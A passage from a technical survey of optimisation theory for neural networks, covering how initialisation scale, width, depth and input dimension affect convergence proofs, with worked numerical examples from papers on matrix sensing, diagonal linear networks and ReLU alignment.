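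Mei and colleagues removed the condition by changing the algorithm. If each step adds random noise and shrinks the weights slightly, the mean-field flow converges to a unique distribution, whose loss is close to the minimum when the noise is weak. The required training time does not depend on the width, but they expect that it can grow exponentially with D, the number of weights per neuron. Their theorem requires a width exponential in the training time, so in the worst case the width would be doubly exponential in D.

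They have no such general result without noise, and they show that the outcome can then depend on the initial weights. In one experiment, they trained a network of 800 neurons to separate two clouds of points with the same centre but different spreads, using an activation function that falls before it rises. Two runs differed only in the initial length of the incoming weight vectors, which was about 0.1 in one and about 0.4 in the other. One run reached a low error and the other stayed at a high one. For an activation that only rises, they proved convergence in high dimensions, provided that the initial network does better than always outputting zero.

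In May 2026, Petit and colleagues extended the conditional theorem to the smooth activations GELU and SiLU, networks with several outputs, and a single attention layer. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use attention to combine information from different positions in a text. Attention scores each position, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 (the softmax function), and takes a weighted average. A layer contains many units that do this, called heads, and in this theorem the number of heads goes to infinity instead of the number of neurons.

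The theorem allows Gaussian initialisation, which is closer to practice than initialising on a sphere. Two other assumptions are less realistic. A real transformer computes attention scores from a product of two trained matrices, K and Q, but the theorem trains the single matrix A = KᵀQ because the gradients of the separate factors violate its smoothness bounds. For attention with vector-valued tokens, it also assumes that, for every non-optimal distribution, a function measuring how much a new head would help has a local maximum with strictly negative curvature. This seems very hard to check before training. Petit and colleagues also add an assumption to correct part of the original proof for bounded activations such as the sigmoid.

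### A map of the starting scales

So far all the weights have started at order 1. In practice the two layers often start at different sizes, and Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, worked out which combinations are lazy. Let c be the factor in front of the output, A the typical size of an outgoing weight and W that of an incoming weight. Apart from a change in the speed of training, only two combinations matter. Write them as powers of the width:

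cAW = m^(−p) and A/W = m^(−q).

While the weights stay near their starting sizes, the network's largest possible output is about m × cAW = m^(1−p). If p is below 1, this is more than enough to fit labels of order 1, so small relative changes to the weights suffice and training is lazy.

If p > 1, some weights have to grow. If the outgoing weights start much smaller than the incoming ones, it can be enough for only the outgoing weights to grow. The output is linear in these weights, so while only they grow, the network still behaves like a linear model with fixed features. They can grow to nearly the size W before the incoming weights move much, which raises the largest output to about m × cW² = m^(1−p+q). This is enough if q > p − 1. If p > 1 and q < p − 1, the incoming weights must grow by a factor that goes to infinity with the width.

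The table shows where some common initialisations fall on this map. The fourth column gives m × cAW for a network with 10,000 neurons and 100 inputs.

| Start | p | q | Largest output near the start | Region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factor 1/√m, weights of order 1 | ½ | 0 | 100 | lazy |
| He rule | ½ | ½ | 20 | lazy |
| Xavier rule, averaged version | 1 | 0 | 2 | boundary |
| Factor 1/m, weights of order 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | boundary |
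| No factor, all weights of size 1/m | 2 | 0 | 0.0001 | condensed |

The usual software version of the Xavier rule falls at the same point as the mean-field scaling, because it averages the input and output counts and so shrinks the incoming weights as the hidden layer widens. The simple version is in the lazy region with the He rule. Two initialisations that practitioners treat as nearly equivalent can therefore have different infinite-width limits. At a width of 10,000, though, their values in the fourth column differ only by a factor of ten, so the limit may be a poor guide to a network of ordinary size.

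The map also shows that what counts as "small" in a small-initialisation condition depends on the width. If the network has no scaling factor in front and all weights have size ε, the boundary for m neurons is at ε = 1/√m. Weights of size 0.01 are small in a network of 100 neurons, on the boundary with 10,000 and large with a million.

Luo and colleagues proved a theorem for each side of the boundary. In the lazy region, they used the kernel argument to show that the loss falls exponentially and that the relative movement of the incoming weights vanishes. On the other side, they proved that the relative movement goes to infinity if training reaches a low loss, but they did not prove that training reaches it. In experiments with four data points and with images of handwritten digits, the measured boundary was close to the predicted one. Beyond it, the neurons that contributed to the output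 gathered around a few directions. This clustering is called condensation, and the region is named after it.

Deeper networks need a different rule, because a factor of 1/m at every layer would make the signal vanish. A sum of m random terms has size about √m, so each hidden layer would multiply the signal by about 1/√m. Greg Yang and Edward Hu's maximal update parametrisation avoids this by keeping the hidden weights at their standard size of about 1/√m. It also initialises the output weights at a smaller size and sets the step size separately for each layer. Petit and colleagues list it among the scalings that let the features change by order 1 at infinite width.

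When hidden weights have size 1/√m and random signs, their contributions mostly cancel, so a neuron's sum over m inputs is of order 1. The contributions from changes learned in training can all have the same sign, so a change of only 1/m in each weight can also alter the sum by order 1. The features then change substantially even though each weight moves by only a fraction 1/√m of its starting size. In a deep network, a small relative movement of the weights therefore doesn't show that training is lazy.

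### Input dimension and the search for a direction

In many learning problems, the label depends on the input x only through v·x, where v is a hidden direction. A neuron must then turn its incoming weights towards v. The overlap s measures its progress, where s is the inner product of v and the weight vector when both have length 1. In d dimensions, the squares of a unit vector's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has size about 1/√d. The overlap of a random vector with v is also about this size, which is 0.018 for d = 3,000. Scaling the starting weights does not change the overlap, because it depends only on the angle.

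Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how long the search takes. In their simplest case, a single neuron with a known activation function learns v from Gaussian inputs, uses each example once, and returns to length 1 after every step. The expected loss depends only on s. Near s = 0, it is a constant minus a multiple of s^k, where k is the first power that appears. They call k the information exponent. Leaving out constants and noise, the overlap grows as

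ds/dt = s^(k−1).

Starting from s = 1/√d, s reaches order 1 in a time that does not depend on d when k = 1, is about ½ ln d when k = 2, and is about d^((k−2)/2)/(k−2) when k > 2. A product of k equal weights starting near zero follows the same growth law early in training, which is why the three-weight network in the earlier example was so much slower than the two-weight one.

Noise increases the number of examples needed. Each step moves the weights by an amount proportional to δ/d, where δ is the step-size parameter, so after M examples the accumulated noise in the overlap is about δ√M/d. This noise would swamp the starting overlap of 1/√d unless δ is at most about √(d/M). The steady growth also requires Mδ/d to reach about d^((k−2)/2). Together, these conditions require M to be of order d^(k−1) for k of 3 or more. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough, up to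 logarithmic factors, and that this algorithm fails with far fewer. For k = 1 the number is of order d, and for k = 2 it is d times a power of log d.

A small change to the activation can change the exponent k. ReLU, the sigmoid and x³ all have k = 1, whereas x² has k = 2. Subtracting 3x from x³ removes the part that correlates with x on Gaussian inputs, which raises k from 1 to 3. In numerical runs with d = 3,000, training used 300,000 examples for x² and 90 million for x³ − 3x, almost all of them to reach a noticeable overlap. Runs that started with an overlap of 0.5 and used 1.5 million examples converged rapidly for both activations.

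A proof that assumes a constant starting overlap, often called a warm start, therefore skips most of the training when k is 2 or more. Adding neurons is not a realistic way to get a warm start by chance, because in 3,000 dimensions the probability that a random neuron has an overlap of at least 0.5 is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰. The mean-field theorems avoid this difficulty only because an infinite population includes neurons near every direction.

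The sign of the overlap also matters, as the sign of u + v did in the two-weight network. Ben Arous and colleagues assume that the overlap starts positive. This assumption is harmless when k is even, because of symmetry, but when k is odd, a neuron that starts with a negative overlap moves towards zero overlap, and their theorem does not cover what happens after that.

### Depth

Multiplying many layers together can make the gradient tiny even from a standard start. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied the simplest case, in which L single weights multiply to give w₁w₂…w_L. For squared error with target y, the same calculation as for two weights gives a PL inequality whose constant is

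μ = the sum over j of (the product of all weights except wⱼ)².

With one input per layer, the Xavier rule draws each weight with mean zero and variance 1, so the product of the weights also has variance 1 at any depth, as intended. But rare, enormous products account for nearly all of that variance. With 50 Gaussian weights, a typical product is about 10⁻¹⁴, and μ is even smaller.

Shamir proved that, with probability exponentially close to 1, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in the depth L to get near the minimum. Like the kernel proof, his proof uses a ball around the starting weights, but it does so to show that convergence is slow rather than fast. The gradient is exponentially small throughout the ball, so gradient descent needs exponentially many steps just to leave it. Wide layers reduce the problem because the size of the signal is an average over many neurons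 and varies much less from layer to layer. This is one reason the deep kernel proofs require more width as the depth increases.

Each layer can instead start close to the identity, the map that leaves its input unchanged. Residual networks do something similar by adding each layer's output to its input. When each layer is a single weight, every wⱼ starts near 1. With 50 weights equal to 1, μ is 50, so the gradient is large. For matrices that start exactly at the identity, Shamir cites a proof by Bartlett and colleagues that the number of steps is polynomial if the target is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues.

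Shamir proved that training again takes exponentially many steps when the target is negative. The product has to pass through zero to reach −1, and weights that all start near 1 shrink together. By the time 50 weights have fallen to 0.7, μ is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and training remains almost stationary until one weight changes sign. A near-identity start therefore helps only if the path to the target avoids this flat region.

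Networks with matrix weights have more room than those with scalar weights to go around the obstacle to training, but the size of the random perturbation then matters. Shamir trained products of two to eight 25 × 25 matrices towards minus the identity, for up to a billion steps. He started each matrix at the identity plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/(dL) per entry, where d = 25 and L is the depth. This is about the largest variance that keeps the product bounded as depth grows, because each layer then multiplies the signal's average squared size by 1 + 1/L, and (1 + 1/L)^L stays below e. Training time did not grow exponentially with depth from this start. It did appear to grow exponentially with the much smaller variance 1/(dL)², which starts the matrices closer to the identity, and under the Xavier rule. At depth eight, typical noise entries are 0.07 for the larger variance and 0.005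 for the smaller.

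## Why do some proofs start with weights close to zero?

Some proofs start with weights close to zero because the early part of training is then easy to solve. A network with tiny weights outputs almost nothing, so its error stays almost exactly equal to the labels for some time, and during that period the updates follow a fixed linear rule. The disadvantage is that these proofs can't rely on the weights hardly moving, as lazy proofs do, because the weights begin next to a saddle and have to grow many times over.

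Researchers have worked this out most fully for low-rank matrix recovery. The task is to find an unknown n × n matrix XXᵀ, where X has n rows but only r* columns. The matrix then has rank r*, meaning that it acts in only r* independent directions. The data are m numbers yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, XXᵀ⟩, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries with known weights Aᵢ. Gradient descent fits a product UUᵀ, where U has r columns, by minimising

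f(U) = (1/4m) Σ (yᵢ − ⟨Aᵢ, UUᵀ⟩)².

Matrix sensing is close to training a neural network. A two-layer network with activation z² and outgoing weights of 1 computes Σ(uⱼ·x)² = xᵀUUᵀx, so each input x is a measurement with A = xxᵀ. Li, Ma and Zhang (2017) use this fact in *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*.

The true rank is usually unknown, so we choose r larger than r*. If U has more entries than there are measurements, many matrices U fit the data perfectly even though UUᵀ is far from XXᵀ. A useful theorem must therefore show that training finds XXᵀ, not only that the loss falls.

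The proofs also assume the restricted isometry property. For some small δ and every low-rank matrix Z, the average of ⟨Aᵢ, Z⟩² must lie within a factor of 1 ± δ of the sum of Z's squared entries. This is a bounded-perturbation condition on the data. In the ideal case, where δ = 0 for all matrices, the loss measures the distance between UUᵀ and XXᵀ.

### Early training as power iteration

With step size μ, one step of gradient descent is

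U ← U + μ(M − E)U,

where M = (1/m) Σ yᵢAᵢ is fixed by the data and E = (1/m) Σ ⟨Aᵢ, UUᵀ⟩Aᵢ depends on the current weights. If U has size α, then E has size α². The term with M changes U by order α and the term with E by order α³. Dropping E gives

Uₜ ≈ (I + μM)ᵗU₀.

Multiplying repeatedly by the same matrix is power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's leading directions. The part of U along a direction with eigenvalue λ grows by the factor 1 + μλ at each step. Suppose M has eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.01, the last an artefact of imperfect measurements, and U starts at 10⁻⁶ in all three directions. With μ = 0.1, the sizes after 100 steps are about 0.014, 0.00013 and 0.0000011. All are still small enough for the approximation to hold, but the first is more than ten thousand times the last.

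A small start also lets the proof use the restricted isometry property, which covers only low-rank matrices, even though U may have full rank. As long as the unwanted directions stay at about size α, UUᵀ is nearly low-rank and the property still applies. Li, Ma and Zhang note that departures from low rank can build up with every step, so the proof must show that training reaches the target before they matter.

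### How small the start must be

Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, turned this picture into a theorem for any r. Write ‖X‖ for the largest singular value of X, σ for the smallest non-zero one, and K = ‖X‖/σ for the condition number. The non-zero eigenvalues of XXᵀ then span a factor of K². Write k for the smaller of r and n. The entries of U start as independent Gaussians with standard deviation α/√r. In the main case r is at least 2r*, δ is at most a constant times K⁻⁴/√r*, and μ is at most a constant times K⁻⁴/‖X‖². The starting scale must satisfy

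α ≲ ‖X‖ · min{ k^(1/4) K^(−1/2) n^(−3/4) (2K²√(n/k))^(−6K²), 1/(K⁷n) },

where ≲ hides a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − Ce^(−cr), after a number of steps

t ≲ (1/μσ²) · ln( (CnK/k) · max{1, Kr*/(k − r*)} · ‖X‖/α ),

the error satisfies

‖UUᵀ − XXᵀ‖/‖X‖² ≲ n^(21/16) K^(81/16) r*^(1/8) k^(−15/16) · (α/‖X‖)^(21/16).

The proof has three phases. In the first, power iteration turns the leading directions of U towards those of X, and the number of steps this takes does not depend on α. In the second, the weakest of the wanted directions grows exponentially from about α to about σ. This takes on the order of ln(σ/α)/(μσ²) steps and moves the weights away from the saddles. In the third, UUᵀ converges to XXᵀ at an exponential rate until it reaches an error floor that depends on α. If the unwanted part of U stayed at size α, the floor would be of order α². The proof allows that part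 to grow slowly, which lowers the exponent to 7/4 by the end of the second phase and to 21/16 by the end of the third. Making α ten times smaller therefore makes the error bound about 20 times smaller and adds a few steps.

The threshold on α is much more restrictive than the step count. With r = n, the threshold is the smaller of 1/(K⁷n) and n^(−1/2)K^(−1/2) times the factor below.

| Condition number K | (2K²)^(−6K²) |
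| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 3 | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁸ |
| 10 | 200⁻⁶⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁸¹ |

For K = 1 and large n, the threshold is of order 1/n. Since α = 1 gives the entries of U the Xavier variance 1/n, the initial weights must be roughly a thousand times smaller than standard when n = 1,000 and ‖X‖ = 1. For K = 10, the threshold includes a factor of 10⁻¹³⁸¹, which makes it too small for double-precision arithmetic, whose smallest positive value is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴. These figures are not exact because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, but no plausible constant would offset a factor that small.

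The exponential factor arises because the wanted directions grow at different rates. The strongest grows K² times as fast as the weakest, so by the time the weakest has grown by a factor G, enough to stand out from the background, the strongest has grown by about G^(K²). The linear approximation holds only if the strongest is still small at that point, so α must be below about G^(−K²). The proof takes G of order 2K² when r = n, and its error estimates raise the exponent to 6K².

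K affects the other conditions too. For Gaussian measurements, the assumption on δ requires m to be of order nr*²K⁸. With K = 10 and r* = 2, this is 4 × 10⁸n, which is more than the number of distinct entries in the matrix unless n is above about 800 million. The limit on μ makes 1/(μσ²) at least of order K⁶, so the step count at K = 10 is a million times a logarithm of about 3,200, ignoring constants.

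Li, Ma and Zhang had already proved recovery for r = n from a special start, in which U₀ is α times an orthonormal matrix. Then U₀U₀ᵀ is α² times the identity, which favours no direction, so the proof can skip the alignment phase. The proof requires α to be at most of order 1/n, with a further limit involving δ. The squared error is then of order α√n/K⁴ throughout a long window of training. For K = 1, n = 1,000 and α = 10⁻¹⁵, the window runs from about 40/μ to 10⁶/μ steps, again ignoring constant factors. They also proved a version for the quadratic network, using a modified gradient descent because that network's measurements lack the restricted isometry property.

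Their more detailed theorem requires δ to shrink as α does, so the number of measurements needed grows without limit as α goes to zero. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi removed this dependence. For the same orthonormal start they need only α ≤ cσ/(K²n), which for K = 10, n = 1,000 and ‖X‖ = 1 is about 10⁻⁶ times a constant. The factor 200⁻⁶⁰⁰ therefore comes from proving alignment from a Gaussian start. The resulting bound on α is a sufficient condition, and the theorem does not imply that training fails above it.

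The experiments used n = 200, r* = 5 and 10,000 measurements. With r = 180 and α = 10⁻³, the training error and the error in the recovered matrix both fell. With α = 0.5, the training error fell to machine precision but the recovered matrix hardly improved, which is the lazy regime. This is good evidence that the initialisation matters, but the target always had K = 1, so the experiments did not test the dependence on K.

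### What a small start costs later

The theorem describes the weights at one point in training. In the run with α = 10⁻³, progress slowed sharply after the initial fall. *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing* (Xiong, Ding and Du, 2023) proves that this slowdown is unavoidable when U has many surplus columns, even if the whole matrix is observed.

A single surplus weight x, whose target is zero, is enough to see why. Its loss is ½x⁴, so gradient flow gives dx/dt = −2x³ and

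x² = α²/(1 + 4α²t).

Starting from α = 0.01, x² stays near 0.0001 for the first thousand time units and does not reach 10⁻⁶ until about t = 250,000. For the full problem, Xiong and colleagues showed that the squared error after t steps is at least of order α⁴/t², ignoring factors that depend on size and conditioning. When U has exactly r* columns, the squared error falls exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on α. So when U has surplus columns, a smaller α lowers the plateau but does not give a fast descent from it.

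The outcome changes if the model is FGᵀ, with separate factors F and G. A surplus direction then has two weights, a and b, and loss ½(ab)². Gradient flow conserves a² − b². If a starts at α and b at α/3, this difference stays at 8α²/9, so a cannot vanish and b decays exponentially at a rate of at least 8α²/9. The time b takes to halve is eventually about 7,800 units for α = 0.01 and about 800 billion for α = 10⁻⁶. Balanced layers simplify many other proofs, but they converge more slowly here because a and b must vanish together.

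Xiong and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds for an example of this kind, so the rate depends on α² in the worst case. They also proved exponential convergence at a rate proportional to α² for general matrix recovery with surplus columns. That theorem requires a step size of at most order α⁴, whereas the example allows steps up to 1/6. They also found that rescaling F and G once, when training is already near a solution, makes the factors unequal and removes α from the rate.

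### The starting scale decides which solution training finds

In the experiments with α = 0.5 and α = 10⁻³, training fitted the measurements both times but found different matrices. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a simpler model in which one can calculate the solution for every α. It is a linear function of d features whose coefficients are differences of squares,

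f(x) = Σ βᵢxᵢ, with βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ².

All the weights pᵢ and qᵢ start at α, so the initial output is zero. When there are fewer examples than features, many β fit the data. If gradient flow reaches zero loss, it ends at the fit that minimises

Q(β) = α² Σ g(βᵢ/α²), where g(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

When α is large, z is small and g is close to z²/4, so training favours coefficients with the smallest sum of squares, as it would in a lazy linear model. When α is very small, z is large and g grows like |z| log |z|, so training favours coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set many of them to zero.

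Take a single example with features (2, 1) and label 2, so that training must satisfy 2β₁ + β₂ = 2. Solving for the minimum of Q gives:

| α | β₁ | β₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

All four solutions fit the example perfectly, but they differ on new data, sometimes greatly. If only s of the d features matter, the sparse solution needs on the order of s log d examples, while the sum-of-squares solution needs on the order of d. This is a reason to start small even if doing so doesn't make convergence easier to prove. In fact, the theorem assumes convergence to zero loss, and Woodworth and colleagues warn that training probably takes longer to escape the saddle at zero when α is smaller.

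Getting close to the sparse limit can require an extremely small initialisation. The paper's sufficient condition for bringing the sum of absolute values within a fraction ε of its minimum B includes α ≤ exp(−d/(εB)). With d = 1,000 features, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is e^(−10,000). The paper's necessary condition is milder and concerns Q itself. For Q to match the sum of absolute values for every direction at once, α must be at most d raised to a negative power of order 1/ε. If the model uses cubes or higher powers instead of squares, which corresponds to greater depth, a polynomially small α is enough.

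*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to starts that are not uniformly small. It expands the implicit penalty for the case where some coefficients start at non-zero pretrained values. To leading order, a coefficient that starts at zero still incurs a penalty proportional to its absolute value. The expansion also implies that a coefficient with a non-zero start can change size with almost no penalty, provided it keeps its sign.

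### Learning one direction at a time

Starting with small weights also makes a network learn different directions in the data at different times. In a two-layer linear network whose layers are already aligned with the data, each direction behaves like the two-weight network, with its own target s in place of 1, and is learned at a time of about ln(1/α)/s. For α = 10⁻⁶, a direction with s = 1 is half learned at t = 13.8 and one with s = ½ at about t = 27, and each transition takes only a few time units. The loss therefore falls in steps, separated by plateaus where the weights are near saddles and the network has learned only some of the directions. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

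Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, asked whether the same happens from a random start at any depth L. They multiplied Gaussian initial weights by α and let α go to zero at fixed width. In the limit, the path out of the origin matches that of a network with one neuron per layer, up to a rotation of the hidden layers, and leads to a point where every weight matrix has rank one. If rank one is not enough to fit the data and the network is wide enough, that point is another saddle. The theorem requires the gradient at zero to have a single strongest direction. Its conclusion holds with probability 1 for up to three layers, but only with probability at least ½ for deeper networks, because they could not rule out that training gets stuck at or near the origin.

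The escape takes time of order ln(1/α) for two layers and α^(−(L−2)) for L > 2 layers. The products of two and three weights discussed earlier differ in the same way. Because the theorem describes a limit, it doesn't give a value of α that is small enough for a particular network.

Jacot and colleagues conjectured that, after the first step, the flow visits saddles of increasing rank until it reaches a minimum. Their simulation of a four-layer network learning a rank-three matrix had the expected three plateaus. The proof stops at the first step for two reasons. The Gaussian start guarantees that the flow leaves the origin in a generic direction, but nothing guarantees that it approaches the next saddle from a generic direction. In deep networks, the second saddle also curves upward in some directions, unlike the origin, so the analysis of the origin does not apply there.

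Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, follow the whole path of training for these networks. They start with the output layer at zero and the columns of the input layer in random directions at right angles to one another, each with squared length 2ρ. Their inputs are whitened, so the features are uncorrelated and equally large. As ρ goes to zero, the network's directions align with the data in a time that does not depend on ρ, while the loss stays at its initial value. Then, by time s·ln(1/ρ), the network has learned every direction of strength above 1/(2s), as far as its width allows. With ρ = 10⁻⁸, it learns a direction of strength 1 at about t = 9 and one of strength ½ at about t = 18. When the dimensions grow in proportion and the number of directions becomes very large, these separate steps merge into a continuous process. The results depend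 on the whitened data and the special start, which allow an exact solution.

Nonlinear networks are harder to analyse. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) studies how homogeneous networks train after their weights escape from zero. In these networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. The only rigorous proofs of saddle-to-saddle dynamics that the paper lists are for diagonal linear networks and for two-layer networks under assumptions about the data. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) credits Kumar and Haupt with characterising the first saddle that homogeneous networks reach after the origin, and says that characterising the full course of training, especially in deeper networks, is still an open problem.

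## How small must the weights be for a ReLU network, and what can go wrong?

A ReLU network that starts near zero also turns before it grows, much like the power iteration in matrix sensing. However, no single matrix governs its early steps, because each neuron responds only to the examples that activate it. Let s(w) be the signed sum of those examples, meaning the sum of yᵢxᵢ over every i with w·xᵢ > 0. While the errors are still close to the labels, gradient flow on the summed loss gives

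dwⱼ/dt ≈ aⱼ s(wⱼ) and daⱼ/dt ≈ wⱼ·s(wⱼ).

The other neurons affect wⱼ only through the network's output, which is negligible, so each neuron moves almost independently. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight turns towards its signed sum, and one with a negative outgoing weight turns away from it. As a neuron turns, it may become active on some examples and inactive on others, which changes s(wⱼ).

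Suppose a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights both have size 10⁻⁶, its outgoing weight is positive, and its incoming weights start at right angles to a signed sum of length 1. If the set of examples that activate the neuron doesn't change, its incoming weights point within 6 degrees of the signed sum after 3 time units, but their size is still only 10⁻⁵. They reach size 1 at about t = 14.5. If the weights start at size 10⁻¹² instead, the neuron turns just as quickly but doesn't reach size 1 until t = 28.

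Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, analysed this alignment phase in the limit where the starting weights and the step size both go to zero. Neurons with positive outgoing weights then climb the function

G(w) = Σ yᵢσ(w·xᵢ)

over vectors w of length 1, and neurons with negative outgoing weights descend it. They end up at its local maxima and minima, of which there are finitely many. For given data, training can therefore produce only finitely many functions, however wide the network is. In one of their experiments, a network with 200 neurons fitted five points on a zigzag. From small weights it usually joined the points with straight lines, and from larger weights it produced a more complicated curve.

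Condensation arises this way in two-layer networks. The number of directions can in principle be large, but Boursier and Flammarion (2024) note in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* that almost every dataset for which theorists have fully described training has only one or two.

A result about the limit of small ε does not apply to any particular starting scale ε. In the limit, growth takes infinitely long, so even the slowest neuron has time to align. At a fixed ε, the neurons have a time of order log(1/ε) to align, and Maennel and colleagues gave no upper bound on how long alignment takes. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2024) gave such a bound for a particular kind of data in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*.

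### An exponentially small threshold

Their theorem concerns two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and training by gradient flow on the exponential or logistic loss. The data must satisfy a separation condition: for some μ > 0, the cosine between any two inputs is at least μ if they have the same label and at most −μ if they do not. The start must be balanced, with each incoming weight vector equal to ε times a fixed vector and outgoing weights of either sign. No neuron may start pointing exactly along the sum of the inputs in the opposite class. With m neurons and n examples, the required scale is

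ε = O(m^(−1/2) exp(−(n/√μ) log n)).

Then, within time O(log n/√μ), every neuron with a positive outgoing weight either activates on all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, or activates on no examples and stops moving. Neurons with negative outgoing weights do the same with the classes swapped. If each group keeps at least one active neuron, the loss eventually falls as 1/t. The stable rank of the incoming weight matrix, a smoothed count of its independent directions, falls to at most 2.

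The network does not need to be wide. A neuron survives if it starts active on at least one example of its own class, and under Gaussian initialisation this happens with probability at least ½. With ten neurons of each sign, the probability that all the neurons of at least one sign die is at most about 0.2 per cent.

The threshold on ε comes from comparing two times. The first is the time the neurons need to align. If we flip the sign of every negative example, all pairs of inputs have a positive cosine, so for inputs of length 1, the signed sum of k active examples has length at least k√μ. A neuron turns at a speed proportional to this length, so it can keep the same k active examples only for a time of order 1/(k√μ). The active examples also change in only one direction. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight can only gain positive examples and lose negative ones. In the slowest case,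 it loses its negative examples one at a time, and adding up 1/(k√μ) for k from n down to 1 gives a total of about log n/√μ.

The approximation must last at least this long. A signed sum has length at most n, so a neuron that starts at size ε has size at most about εe^(nt) at time t. The output of m such neurons is at most mε²e^(2nt), which reaches 1 at

t = (1/n) log(1/(√m ε)).

Requiring log n/√μ to be smaller than this and solving for ε gives the threshold.

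The exponent contains n because one neuron may have a single active example and turn slowly, while another has n active examples and may grow n times as fast. The slow neuron must finish turning before the fast one becomes large. The exponent K² in matrix sensing arises for a similar reason. Averaging the loss over the examples instead of summing it would slow both turning and growth by a factor of n and leave the threshold unchanged.

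The table gives the size of the exponential factor. Its last column includes a constant that the O notation hides. The explicit condition in Min and colleagues' appendix has an exponent at least 64 times larger.

| Examples n | μ = 1 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.1, with the factor of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.004 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴⁸⁷ |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻³² | 10⁻²⁰²⁴ |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁶³² | 10⁻⁴⁰⁴⁷⁷ |

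For μ = 0.1, the factor drops below the smallest positive double-precision number at four examples with the hidden constant, and at 58 even without it. At the best possible separation, μ = 1, where all the inputs lie on one line, the factor is still n⁻ⁿ.

Min and colleagues show that the condition is sufficient, but not that training fails above the threshold. The derivation suggests that training may often succeed there, because the proof combines the slowest possible turning with the fastest possible growth.

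### What happens at larger scales

Their experiments used much larger starting weights. In one, they trained 50 neurons on two examples with the same label, drawing every weight from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10⁻⁶. When μ was about 0.1, all the active positive neurons had aligned by step 7,000. When μ was 0.001, some had not, and one was still not aligned at step 21,000. Without its hidden constant, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.002 in the first case and 10⁻²⁰ in the second, which agrees with these results. With the constant, the first threshold would be below 10⁻¹²⁰, yet alignment succeeded at 10⁻⁶. Poor separation slows alignment, but the full bound is far stricter than necessary here.

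They also trained 50 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Raw pixel values are never negative, so no two images can have a negative cosine. Subtracting the average image from each one made the data approximately satisfy the separation condition. The neurons were well aligned after about 2,000 steps, and the loss began to fall after about 3,000. The stable rank ended close to 1 because the two classes pointed in almost opposite directions. They tested two other pairs of digits as well.

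The weights again started as independent Gaussians with standard deviation 10⁻⁶, so the layers were not balanced as the theorem requires. This probably matters little, because growth from a small start makes the initial mismatch negligible, as in the two-weight network. However, an outgoing weight may change sign during training, which can't happen from a balanced start. For 2,000 images, the batch size in one of the runs, the exponential factor would be about 10⁻⁶⁶⁰⁰ even at μ = 1. The experiment therefore shows alignment well outside the theorem's conditions, but it can't confirm the formula for ε.

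In another run, Min and colleagues fixed the outgoing weights at +1 or −1 and trained only the incoming ones. The loss still became small, but there was no separate alignment phase. When the outgoing weight has magnitude 1, even a tiny incoming vector grows without being slowed from the first step, so the delay before growth depends on both layers starting small.

### Inputs at right angles

The threshold goes to zero as μ does, so the theorem gives no usable initialisation for orthogonal inputs. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, had already proved convergence to zero loss for such inputs, using squared error and a balanced initialisation. Their threshold is also exponentially small in n, roughly m^(−1/2)e^(−cn) for some constant c.

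Boursier and colleagues avoid the dependence on μ by relying on neurons that start active on the right examples. When inputs are orthogonal, the active examples do not move a neuron's weights in the direction of an inactive one, so a neuron cannot become active on new examples during alignment. The theorem therefore requires at least one neuron with a positive outgoing weight that starts active on every positively labelled example, and one with a negative outgoing weight that starts active on every negatively labelled example. Under Gaussian initialisation, a neuron is active on each example independently with probability 1/2. With 50 positive examples, the probability that a given neuron is active on all of them and has a positive outgoing weight is 2⁻⁵¹, so the network needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ neurons. They expect narrower networks to reach zero loss too, but their theorem does not cover them.

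After alignment, one group of neurons grows and fits the labels of one sign while the other group stays tiny. The weights then stay near a second saddle until the other group grows. In an experiment with two examples, the weights left the first saddle after about 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000. The two signed sums differ in length by a factor of two, which predicts about this ratio of escape times. A local PL inequality then gives exponential convergence to a network equivalent to one with two neurons. As the starting scale goes to zero, the final weights have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that fit the data.

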